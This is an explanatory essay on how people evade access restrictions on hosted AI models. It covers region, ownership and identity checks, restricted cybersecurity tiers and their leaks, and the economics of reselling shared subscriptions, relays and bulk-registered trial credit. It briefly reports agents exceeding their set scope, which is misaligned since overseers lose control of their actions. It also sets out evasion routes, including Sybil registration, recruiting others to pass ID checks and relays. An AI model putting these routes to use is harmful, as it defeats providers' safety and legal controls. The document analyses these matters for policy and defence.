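# Evading access restrictions on powerful AI models through memberships, vouchers, invitations and resale

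## Restrictions on access to hosted AI models, and what counts as evading them

The companies that build the most capable AI models mostly keep them on servers they control and sell access over the internet. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both work this way, and neither sells to everyone. They turn customers away because of their country, ownership or intended use, and sometimes because the customers can't prove who they are. Governments have begun to add their own limits.

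Many people outside those limits use the models anyway. Customers in China, Russia and Iran cannot directly use OpenAI's API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive answers. Yet *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial services that claimed to sell access to such models, and traced them to 187 research papers. Most of the papers' authors worked at institutions in places where access is restricted, such as China.

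Evasion means using a model, or helping someone else use it, when the provider (the company that runs the model and sells access) would have refused had it known the facts. Much evasion is not criminal. Most restrictions are contract terms, and the usual penalty is a closed account. Some people who evade restrictions also have ordinary motives. Zhang and colleagues decline to treat a researcher's use of an unofficial service as misconduct in itself, because official access can be expensive and is unavailable in some places.

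### What a customer buys

Running a language model requires its weights, which are a very large file of numbers, and computers to process them. The provider of a hosted model keeps both. Customers send requests to the provider's machines and receive answers, but never hold a copy of the model.

An individual usually opens an account and pays a flat monthly subscription to use the model on a website or in an app. A software developer more often pays for the API by the amount used. Each request carries an API key, a secret string that works like a password and tells the provider which account to charge. The provider measures use in tokens, units of text about the length of a short word or part of one. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, points out that the same use can cost far more by the token than under a flat subscription, and the difference matters a great deal to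 resellers.

Credit is usage already attached to an account. OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026) cover credit that customers have paid for in advance and credit that the company gives away in promotions. Both kinds normally expire after a year. Customers may not sell, trade or give away their credit, and OpenAI may cancel the credit or close the account of anyone who tries.

The provider of a hosted model can refuse any request because every request arrives at its own machines. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) allow the company to suspend a customer's access at any time without notice. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement for businesses allows it to suspend a customer who breaks the agreement, or when the law or a security emergency requires it. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this power, because anyone with a copy and enough hardware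 can run the model without an account. A licence may still forbid certain uses, but the developer then has to find the offender and enforce the licence, which gives it much less control than being able to refuse requests.

### The kinds of restriction

Region is the oldest and bluntest limit. OpenAI lists the countries where it supports the API and treats all others as unsupported. The list includes some countries that are not American allies, such as Afghanistan. The rule applies to people who offer access in an unsupported place as well as those who use it there. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* states that paying with a method from outside the supported countries also leads to a block. Anthropic has a similar rule, and its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) cites legal, regulatory and security risks as the reasons.

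In the same announcement, Anthropic added an ownership limit because companies from restricted regions had kept buying access through subsidiaries abroad. It now refuses any company that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in unsupported regions, wherever the company operates. Anthropic argues that governments such as China's can compel these companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It also fears distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Its reasons are partly commercial, since it counts competition with American and allied technology firms among the risks.

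Identity checks require customers to prove who they are. Under Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, some users must present a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, and organisations must also supply a legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic says it does this to prevent abuse, enforce its policies and meet legal obligations. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company needs to make sure users are eligible. An identity check excludes few people by itself. It is useful mainly because it lets a provider apply its other restrictions to a known person or company. It can also restrict access by country, as in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, which requires an ID from a supported country.

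Usage quotas limit how much one account may consume. OpenAI varies its limits with the account's activity and subscription level, and forbids business customers from arranging their use to avoid them. OpenAI gives no reason in the clause, but its pricing suggests one, since a flat-price subscription only makes sense for the seller if customers can't use one subscription in place of twenty. Quotas also depend on each party having only one account. Opening many accounts to multiply an allowance is a Sybil attack, which OpenAI tries to limit by letting each individual verify only one account or organisation.

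Some access depends on what the customer intends to do with the model. OpenAI may ask an organisation about its intended use and may include compliance or risk screening in its review. It also requires separate approval for some models and programmes, the strictest of which are restricted tiers. Ordinary contracts can ban certain uses too. Anthropic, for example, does not let consumers use Claude to train other AI models or build competing products. Restrictions on purpose are probably the hardest to check in advance, because documents can't establish a company's plans the way they can establish its address.

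The last kind of restriction comes from a government. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after a US export control directive. Export controls are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign users, and a hosted model's foreign users may include people in the customer's own office. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check whether foreign national employees, contractors or affiliates could reach frontier models through workplace software, and to look for indirect integrations that might call such a model without anyone choosing it.

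### Three forms of evasion

All of these limits depend on facts that the provider can't observe directly. The provider has only an account, a payment, perhaps an ID, and a stream of requests. A restriction holds only if the information on file is true, the party on file controls the login, and the requests come from that party. Someone can evade the restriction by making any one of these conditions false.

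1. A false claim to be eligible. The customer opens an account in their own interest and misstates something that matters: location, ownership, identity, purpose, or the fact that they already have an account. The link breaks at registration, or whenever the customer next gives a false answer.
2. The transfer of genuine eligibility to someone else. An eligible person or company passes the checks honestly and then lets another party use the account, subscription, credit or invitation. The record was true when the provider made it. The link breaks afterwards, when control changes hands.
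3. Use through an intermediary. The account holder keeps control of the account and forwards other people's requests through it. The link breaks at each request, since the provider sees the intermediary and not the person who wrote the prompt.

False claims, account transfers and intermediaries call for different defences. Better documents and better checks on them help against false claims. They do much less against a transfer, because the documents are real. The provider has to notice from the account's activity that someone else is using it, or repeat the check when the new user can't prepare for it. With an intermediary, even a repeated check may not reveal that someone else is using the model, because the verified party is still there to pass it.

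In practice, sellers combine these forms. A relay, a server that forwards many customers' requests through accounts it controls, is an intermediary, but someone has to supply the accounts. Qian describes merchants who register accounts in bulk, which involves false claims, and agents who recruit real people in poorer countries to pass verification for someone else, which is a transfer. Hardly anyone runs the whole chain. A front company set up in a permitted country to buy for a customer who is not permitted makes a false claim about its beneficial owner (whoever ultimately owns or controls it), even if every other detail it gives is correct.

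### Borrowed logins and travellers

Suppose an employee lends a colleague her ChatGPT login for an afternoon. OpenAI forbids this and tells the colleague to open his own account. Its reasons are that sharing exposes personal and payment data, that misuse is more likely when several people use one account, and that the service adapts to one person's habits. None of these reasons concerns eligibility. If the colleague could have opened his own account, he has avoided only a fee and a usage limit. The loan is still a transfer, and OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* forbid making an account available to anyone else. This blanket ban makes some sense, because the same loan to a colleague in an unsupported country would evade the region rule and look much the same in the account record.

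The rules are looser for companies. OpenAI lets a customer's affiliates use the customer's account, provided the customer takes responsibility for what they do, but each login within the account must belong to a single user. The verified party can therefore be an organisation with thousands of users, and the provider relies on that organisation to know who they are.

Suppose a customer from a supported country flies to an unsupported one and turns on a VPN, which routes her connection through a server elsewhere so that it seems to start there. Her identity, payment and home address are all genuine. But OpenAI applies its rule to access *from* an unsupported country, and warns customers that they may have trouble logging in while visiting one. She is therefore misrepresenting her location, the one fact in dispute, which is a very mild form of evasion. Using the same VPN at home for privacy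 evades no restriction, because it hides nothing that would have changed the provider's decision to give her access.

The region check can also block customers who are in a supported country. According to OpenAI, a customer who has returned home may still see the unsupported-country error because her device earlier connected from abroad. The check only infers a person's location from data left by devices and connections.

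### Authorised and unauthorised resale

Many intermediaries are legitimate. OpenAI lets business customers build its models into their own applications and offer those to the public. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, also records this permission in the version dated January 2026. Most people who use such an application have never had an account with the provider, and the application's owner is responsible for what they do. However, the owner may not resell or lease access to the account, or buy, sell or transfer API keys. An application that only passes text back and forth for a fee comes very close to reselling access.

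Some resale is allowed. Anthropic's *K12 Terms*, written for schools, bar customers from reselling the service "except as expressly approved by Anthropic", and OpenAI provides for customers who pay through a reseller. Large cloud companies are the main example of authorised resellers, and Anthropic lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft services among the routes to Claude. Customers who buy there use an intermediary that the provider chose, on terms the provider agreed to. A reseller is authorised only if it has the provider's permission, whatever its price or technical design.

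Outsiders can't easily tell whether a service has the provider's permission, so researchers look for visible signs. Zhang and colleagues count a service as a "shadow API" if it gives indirect access to proprietary models, bypasses the provider's regional limits, sells access through credentials or credit it issues itself, and does not publicly document where it sends requests. They expect documented channels, by contrast, to have a verifiable corporation, legal terms, corporate invoices and service only in authorised regions. Individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 shadow APIs they identified, and only one of the 17 had a valid corporate registration.

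A routing service that discloses which providers it passes requests to is not a shadow API under Zhang and colleagues' definition, though technically it does the same job as a relay. Qian writes that legitimate routing services differ in their business, because they charge standard rates under transparent agreements with the providers and exist to save developers trouble. That seems right for the established ones. But a router can name its providers to customers without having the providers' permission to resell. If it sold into an unsupported country without approval, it would still be an unauthorised reseller.

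They also exclude forwarding software that a user runs with their own key, because the user remains the provider's direct customer and the provider can still check and cut off that person. If the arrangement disguises where the user is, the problem is a false claim about location, not resale.

### Theft of credentials

Someone who steals a password or an API key also uses another person's account, but without the account holder's consent. A victim of theft wants the intruder out, so Anthropic can require account holders to report unauthorised access at once, and OpenAI advises them to change the password and add a second login step. These measures don't work when the holder has transferred access willingly, because that holder has been paid or is doing a favour and has good reason to keep quiet when the provider asks questions.

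The two problems overlap in the supply of accounts. Qian reports that accounts bought with stolen or fraudulent cards can enter a relay's stock at almost no cost to the operator, though their share of that stock is difficult to verify. In those cases the payment is stolen, and the cardholder may never have had an account with the provider. Such a cardholder has no login to secure and learns of the purchase, if at all, from a bank statement.

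## Restricted tiers and invitation-only programmes

A restricted tier is a model, or a setting of a model with fewer refusals, that only approved customers may use. The best-documented tiers are for cybersecurity. A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software can help the bank fix it or help a thief break in. Anthropic's public models therefore block most cyber work, according to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The blocks also stop a lot of honest work, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore vet security professionals and relax the safeguards for those who pass.

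### One model with different safeguards

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, with safeguards that route questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 had the cyber safeguards lifted, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards*, and went only to selected organisations. Their successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, also share one underlying model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that customers can reach the Mythos version only through one of two verification programmes, one for security teams and one for life scientists. Access depends on how Anthropic's records list the customer's account, so anyone who gains control of an approved account also gets its access.

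Anthropic tested the effect of its safeguards by giving another model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten challenges that required planning and carrying out a cyber operation in several stages, with five attempts at each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that, without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. At the lowest level of approval, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. At the next level, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. Almost all the offensive capability therefore becomes available at the second level. The test doesn't measure how much the lowest level helps with ordinary defensive work, such as analysing malware.

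OpenAI restricts its models with separate filters that screen requests and with training that teaches the model itself to refuse some of them. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two access tiers that roughly match these two layers. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around a general model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less. OpenAI tested both on a set of advanced requests, such as combining several software flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its filters on and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. A leaked Blue account is therefore probably far less useful to an attacker than a leaked Red one, though Blue may still help defenders a great deal with easier work.

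OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI planned to release the model widely but to limit its advanced cyber features to a group of testers at first, and later offer them through Daybreak Blue. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name them.

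### Getting in

Some programmes, such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing, work by invitation. Glasswing began in April 2026 and gave the Mythos model to organisations that secure critical software. In June Anthropic added 150 more, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Invitations suit a small early release because the provider knows whom it picked, but they become impractical when thousands of security teams want access.

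OpenAI has taken applications for its Trusted Access for Cyber programme since it opened in February 2026. The programme began with automated identity checks, then added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* describes. In April OpenAI told CyberScoop that it was expanding the programme to "thousands of individuals and organizations". In November it said Daybreak had "thousands" of participants, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Neither figure is a count of those with the more permissive Red access. The newest restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, went first to a limited number of Red customers.

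In October 2026 Anthropic merged Glasswing with an older programme that took applications. The rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* create three tiers.

| Tier | Who may apply | Main permitted work | Approved users | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | No default limit for organisations; one for an individual | Two days |
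| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised simulated attacks and development of attack tools | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised high-risk tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Up to 25 | None |

Suppose an electricity company wants Red Team Access for its own testers. An administrator applies for the whole organisation, proves his identity and gives the company's registration details. The company identifies the testing team and its leader, gives the team's approximate size, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also provide evidence of a security programme, such as a current certificate from an outside auditor, and of the team's skill, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. Because it runs critical infrastructure, it must also show that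 it is listed in a sector register. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently and says a screenshot usually isn't enough.

If the company already qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that while Anthropic reviews the rest. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government, and the company would have to list the work it couldn't do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid doesn't by itself qualify a company for the top tier, but Help Net Security reported that existing Glasswing members moved there without new approval for the models they already used.

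The company must also attest to its own security measures, which for Red Team Access include background checks, company-controlled devices, limits on outbound network traffic and phishing-resistant login. Anthropic can enforce some of these itself. Its developer console keeps the restricted tier off until the relevant settings meet the requirements, and an organisation that exceeds its user limit loses access until it is back within the limit. But Anthropic can't tell from its own servers whether the company ran the background checks.

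### Purpose, monitoring and removal

Anthropic approves each customer for specific purposes. By default, customers may use the restricted tiers only for security work on their own systems or for independent research into vulnerabilities. A firm that tests other companies' systems needs a further approval for each service it offers. Anthropic accepts services in which the firm's staff operate the model and the client receives only finished work. For defensive work, it also accepts products in which the client can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet accept products that let the client write prompts, which would work much like a relay for people Anthropic had never vetted.

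OpenAI's rules are similar. The Lithuanian edition of its application form, *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui*, includes the participants' contract in English. A customer may give access only to its own personnel who need it, and only for defensive or authorised security work. It may not share or sell the login details, or the capabilities they unlock, without OpenAI's written consent. The ban on selling capabilities also covers intermediaries who sell use of the model but keep the login to themselves.

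Approval doesn't remove every limit. Anthropic forbids users in every tier from carrying out extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working) and mass destruction of data. Its programme relaxes only the cyber safeguards, so an approved penetration tester gets no extra help with biology.

Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data, by default for 30 days with Mythos models, because monitoring for misuse depends on a record of what customers ask. Amazon Bedrock, one of the cloud services that sell Claude, doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags, so Anthropic has withheld the programme from most Bedrock customers. However, organisations already exempt from data retention can keep that exemption for internal use, which presumably leaves Anthropic with less to examine if something goes wrong. Anthropic plans a system that stores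 the data in the customer's own cloud and still runs automated checks on it.

Renewal is a weakness of these programmes. Anthropic's rules set no expiry date for an approval, and an administrator can add users later without a new application. In the upper two tiers, those users must belong to the team named in the application. OpenAI relies on customers to report material changes and treats failure to do so as a breach of contract. A company sold a year after approval may therefore keep its access until it reports the sale or the provider notices.

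Both companies can remove a customer quickly. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access whenever it sees activity that violates its policies, and OpenAI may suspend a customer without a refund. OpenAI also makes most customers cover third-party claims that arise from misuse of their access, with no cap. This liability gives a large bank good reason to police its staff, but is unlikely to deter a company with no assets.

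### Designs for finer control

These programmes put customers into broad tiers, and one approval unlocks a range of work. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes tying the check to the type of answer instead. The provider and outside experts would sort sensitive knowledge into categories by subject and risk, then decide what a user must prove to access each one. In the paper's biology example, basic knowledge is open to everyone. Protocols for CRISPR gene editing require an ID check. Knowledge about the surface proteins of viruses requires a biosafety certificate.

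Wybitul's test question is "What features of viral surface proteins are recognized by human antibodies?" A vaccine researcher might well ask it, but so might someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system, and the provider can't tell from the wording alone which of them is asking.

An unverified user sends the question. The system classifies the answer as high-risk and finds no certificate on the user's record, so it refuses and tells the user which verification would unlock the answer. If the category is unclear, the system can let the model write an answer but log the exchange and review the answer before releasing it. When a user with a biosafety certificate sends the same question, the system releases the answer. A user who has only shown an ID would get the CRISPR protocols but not this answer.

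Wybitul's design targets users who split a plainly dangerous task into small, harmless-looking questions and then combine the answers. A filter that checks only the wording of each question lets these questions through. Under the design, even small questions require a credential if they fall into a sensitive category, however they are worded.

The burden on other users could be small. Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect 0.85% of queries. For comparison, he cites an existing filter that wrongly refuses about 0.5%. An ID check would cost under $2 per user. These figures suggest the idea is practical, at least in biology, but nobody has tested the system as a whole.

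The hard part is recognising the category. Wybitul considers three ways to do it:

- The provider could train a separate model for each set of permissions. An unauthorised user then can't extract the missing knowledge, but the provider might have to maintain dozens of models.
- It could confine each kind of sensitive knowledge to its own module within one model and check permission whenever the module activates. This is still only a theory.
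- It could put filters around a single model. Providers already know how to do this, but a filter is often weaker than the model it guards, and attackers can exploit the gap.

Daybreak Red resembles the separate-model option, which is manageable when there are only a couple of tiers. Anthropic's programme is closer to the filters.

Wybitul's design still assumes that the certificate holder is the person typing. It doesn't stop a virologist from lending out her account or forwarding questions for a stranger, but it limits the damage because her account would unlock only virology. The design also ties a person's name to sensitive questions, which Wybitul acknowledges is a surveillance risk, and it could exclude researchers in countries that don't issue the right certificates.

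Providers can also design a tier around its customers. This approach, usually called differential access, aims to give defenders a lead over attackers. Everyone gets the weaker capabilities, vetted defenders get stronger ones, and only a handful of organisations get the most dangerous. The provider looks for customers who protect many people and can keep the tool secure. These criteria can conflict. For example, a small water company may be vital to its town but have nobody who can run a powerful model safely.

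A provider can help such a company without giving it access to the model, so far more organisations benefit from restricted models than hold approved accounts. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a product that uses Mythos 5 to scan a business customer's code and suggest repairs. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which approved consultancies and security firms use the restricted models on their clients' behalf without giving the clients access.

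Outside safety testers need a different kind of access because they may have to see a model's internal workings as well as its answers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box access. A tester with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs, while white-box access also shows the internals. The paper offers an Access–Risk Matrix for assessing the security risks of outside access, and recommends giving each tester only the access the job requires, with an end date. An end date would suit commercial tiers too, because the provider would have to review the customer again when the approval lapsed.

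### How access leaks from approved organisations

Leaks can start with an approved organisation's own staff. On Anthropic's Team plan, Defense Access applies to every user in the organisation, including those who do no security work, and any of them could ask the model a question for a friend. The upper tiers restrict access more tightly through user limits and named teams, but the provider still has to trust the employer's judgement of its own staff.

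Contractors make the limits of approved access even less clear. Anthropic asks companies that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply for itself, which at least brings the firm under review. OpenAI's government programme lets contractors and suppliers use the access for approved government work, but forbids them to resell it or use it for their own business. A contractor with several clients could easily break these rules, and the model's answers would look the same whichever client they served.

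Partner programmes can also extend access to the partners' clients. OpenAI's partners include Accenture, IBM and PwC, which have many clients. An employee of a partner can put a client's questions to the model and return the answers without the client ever logging in. Screening the client is then largely up to the partner. OpenAI says the safeguards can include identity verification, logging and a defined scope for each test, depending on the work.

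A forwarded invitation is less of a problem if it only lets the recipient apply. Some companies that build on Claude can give their customers a link to enrol in Anthropic's programme, but whoever opens it still has to link an account and apply. An invitation that grants access directly is much riskier, because anyone who holds it can use it or pass it on.

Software agents create another gap. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task over many steps, often with little supervision. It works under an approved customer's credentials, but its instructions may come from an unapproved colleague or from text planted in a document. Either way, the provider sees an approved account. OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to isolate their agents, specify which systems and actions are allowed, and monitor what the agents do. An agent may also exceed its instructions without any outsider's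 involvement. OpenAI had this problem with earlier models in the summer of 2026, and *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the new model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set.

Providers can make leaked credentials less useful. Since September 2026 OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to log in with a hardware security key, a small physical device, so a stolen password alone isn't enough. Anthropic's Defense Access accepts only API keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it stops accepting static keys altogether. These measures guard against theft but do little against an approved user who enters questions for someone else.

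Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported in April that a handful of people in a private online forum had used Claude Mythos Preview without authorization since the day Anthropic announced its limited release. The group still had access when Bloomberg published. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed source and documents it had seen. According to Fortune (2026), which was relaying Bloomberg's reporting, one member was a contractor for Anthropic, and the group had not used the model for cyberattacks.

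Anthropic confirmed less than this. It said in a statement, quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*, that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. It had found no evidence that the activity went beyond its suppliers or affected its own systems. If Bloomberg's account is right, the access came through Anthropic's own supply chain, and stricter vetting of Glasswing members would not have prevented it. One case can't show how common this kind of access is, but it suggests that a provider should hold its contractors to at least the standard it sets for customers.

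### Who gets to choose

These programmes give a few AI companies a great deal of power over the cybersecurity industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes a new centre of power, because these companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. A testing firm that Anthropic turns down must compete with firms it approved. An independent researcher can't apply for Red Team Access, however good her record.

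The early choices favoured large, established organisations. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase among the participants, alongside big security firms. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in whom it approves, as Fortune reports that the company regards sales for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue. When providers don't name the organisations they admit, outsiders can't judge whether the selection was fair.

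OpenAI replies that it wants to make the tools "as widely available as possible while preventing misuse". Both OpenAI and Anthropic have widened access, and both subsidise it. Anthropic has promised $35 million in credits for open-source security, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says future expansions will cover organisations in the US and overseas. Anthropic also publishes its criteria, so applicants at least know what evidence they need.

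Supporters can also point out that Glasswing members found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The figure comes from Anthropic's survey of some of its partners. It is good evidence that selected defenders used the model, but not that a wider release would have done more harm than good.

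The case for restricting a tool also depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers who take models with published weights and remove the guardrails. Their argument is strong for tasks those open models already do well, but much weaker for abilities that only the restricted models have.

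When a government is involved, the company no longer decides alone, but for Anthropic's top tier that government is only the US, which has its own interests and uses such models itself. Foreign banks and power companies may reasonably object to the US government helping to decide how well they can test their own systems. In their replies, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly discuss how many people get access and largely leave open who decides. Rejected applicants to Anthropic's programme can reapply after seven days, but the rules list no appeal to anyone outside the company.

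## Shared subscriptions, credits and invitation codes as sources of resold access

Unauthorised resellers also sell access to the ordinary public models, usually for far less than the provider charges. Qian reports that Chinese developers can buy access to Claude for as little as 10% of the official price. A common rate is one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens, or about 15%. Okta, which sells login and identity software, found discounts of 70% to 90% on subscriptions.

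Some sellers charge even less. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) tracked 49 relays, and the ten cheapest had median discounts of 94% to 98%. One package offered $3,333 of Claude usage for 425 yuan, which is about $64, or 2% of list price. (Lenhard converts this to $0.13 of usage per dollar spent, but the correct figure is 0.13 yuan per dollar of usage.) These are advertised prices, and some relays secretly substitute a cheaper model, so 2% of list price may not buy genuine access.

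A reseller can still sell the real model for less than the provider does if it gets its own access for much less than list price, which it can do in several ways.

### Flat-rate memberships

Suppose a plan costs S a month, and the same usage at the plan's limit would cost V at the API's list price. A reseller that sells all of this usage at a fraction d of list price takes in d × V and pays S, so it makes money when d is greater than S/V.

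Suppose S is $200 and V is $2,000. If the reseller sells the whole allowance, it breaks even at 10% of the list price, and at 15% it takes in $300 and keeps $100. If its customers use only half the allowance, or the provider closes the account halfway through the month, the break-even price doubles to 20%.

The $2,000 figure was once a common rule of thumb. tbreak reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis tested it in June 2026 by running long coding tasks on OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans until they hit their weekly limits. The results, given in Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall*, were several times higher. Dobrushskiy's *What a Claude Max weekly limit is actually worth (in API dollars)* gives a lower figure for Claude, about $1,100 a week, based on 80 automated coding tasks the developer tracked.

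| Estimate for a $200 plan | Monthly usage at list price | Break-even resale price |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative example | $2,000 | 10% |
| Dobrushskiy, Claude (four weeks) | about $4,400 | 4.5% |
| SemiAnalysis, Claude | about $8,000 | 2.5% |
| SemiAnalysis, ChatGPT | about $14,000 | 1.4% |

The two Claude estimates probably differ because the value of a limit depends on the kind of work and on when someone measures it. By either estimate, a reseller could charge a tenth of list price and still make a profit before its other costs. Qian argues that resellers charging 10% or 5% of list price must also earn income from selling customers' logs. Some may need to, especially those that lose many accounts, but the estimates don't imply that all of them do.

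In the simplest version of this business, a few people share a login. *Half the ‘AI APIs’ You’re Buying Are Lying to You* (gogoduck912, 2026) describes operators who split a $200 Claude plan among five strangers at about $55 each. The operator keeps $75, or about 30% of revenue, but replacing closed accounts cuts the margin to between 15% and 20%. gogoduck912 is anonymous and the figures are unverified. The essay also claims that technical changes at Anthropic had almost ended the resale of memberships by January 2026. That claim looks too strong, because Qian still listed split plans as a source of supply in May.

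A whole account costs much more. Cheng's *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers* reports that in November 2026 one shop charged $180 a month for a Claude Max account, which Anthropic sold for $100 (*What is the Max plan?*). Another seller asked 1,300 yuan, about $195, and guaranteed only the first login, according to HK01's *Claude實名驗證催生灰色產業 帳號商疑赴印尼農村找大媽刷臉註冊*. These buyers pay a premium because they can't subscribe themselves. Dobrushskiy valued the $100 plan at about $2,100 of usage over four weeks. If that still holds, a heavy user paying $180 can still get tokens at about 9% of list price. The founder of a Chinese image-generation company told Cheng that he usually needs the allowance of six or seven Max accounts.

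### How limits and prices change the calculation

A usage cap lowers V. If the provider in the first example halves the allowance to $1,000, the break-even price rises from 10% to 20%.

The period over which usage is capped also affects how profitable resale is. Suppose a plan costs $50 a week and allows $20 of usage in every five-hour window. An office worker who fills two windows a day, five days a week, uses $200 a week. A reseller with customers at all hours can fill every window and sell about $670 of usage, so it breaks even at about 7% of list price. Adding a weekly cap of $300 wouldn't affect the office worker, but it would raise the reseller's break-even price to about 17% of list price.

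In July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers, which it expected to affect fewer than 5% of them. It told VentureBeat that it had seen subscribers share accounts and resell access. It told subscribers, in an announcement quoted by Willison (2025), that some people ran Claude around the clock and that one had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan".

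A device limit reduces how many people can share a subscription directly, which raises the price for each of them. Five people splitting a $200 plan at cost pay $40 each, but if the provider allows only two devices, two people have to pay $100 each. The limit does little against a relay, which sends many people's requests through what counts as one device.

Metered pricing removes the gap. If the provider charges list price for every token, S equals V and the reseller loses money on any discount. Tom's Guide's *The math doesn't work* reported that Anthropic planned to move Claude Fable 5 from flat-rate plans to metered credits after 22 June 2026 unless it found more capacity. Anthropic suspended the model before making the change. By November it had given Fable its own weekly limit within the Max plan, which keeps the flat price but restricts how much of that model a reseller can get from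 one subscription.

The provider bears most of the loss from shared memberships, because a flat price is profitable only if most subscribers use much less than their allowance. SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic breaks even on its two cheaper paid plans when subscribers use about 20% of their allowance, and that OpenAI's comparable plans become unprofitable above 11.4%. If costs rise in proportion to use, a fully used $100 Claude plan costs Anthropic about $500 to serve, a loss of $400. The same usage would cost about $2,100 at list price, but Anthropic loses that much only if the buyers would otherwise have paid full price, and many of them couldn't have. Sharing also leads to tighter limits for honest subscribers.

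This kind of resale breaks OpenAI's ban on making an account available to anyone else. Anthropic says sharing and resale both violate its policy, and HK01 reports that the policy in force from 12 November 2026 expressly bans unauthorised resale.

### Free trial credit

When a provider gives new customers free credit, it pays for the first tokens used on each account, so a reseller pays only to create or buy the account. If an account costs c and comes with credit worth C, which the reseller sells at a fraction d of its value, resale is profitable when d × C is greater than c.

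Qian reports that resellers register accounts in bulk to collect Anthropic's $5 free credit. At a tenth of list price, each credit brings in 50 cents, so the account has to cost less than that for the reseller to profit. A $100 credit brings in $10, so resellers have good reason to look for the larger credits that cloud companies offer.

Okta found one service that explained on its website how it pooled accounts that came with bonus credit. The service charged customers 5% to 15% of the official price per token. Its advertisements mentioned the $100 credit that Amazon gave new cloud customers, who could spend it on Claude through Bedrock. A configuration mistake revealed that the service had 881 users, 872 of them active.

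This is unusually direct evidence, because the seller described its own supply. But Okta calls fraudulent registration only probable, and a seller might advertise bonus credit to avoid admitting to something worse, such as using stolen cards. One service is also too little evidence to estimate how much of the market relies on trial credit.

The cloud company bears the loss here, though Anthropic may still get paid for the tokens, depending on their contract. Registering accounts in bulk for this purpose is a Sybil attack. Selling promotional credit also breaks OpenAI's terms.

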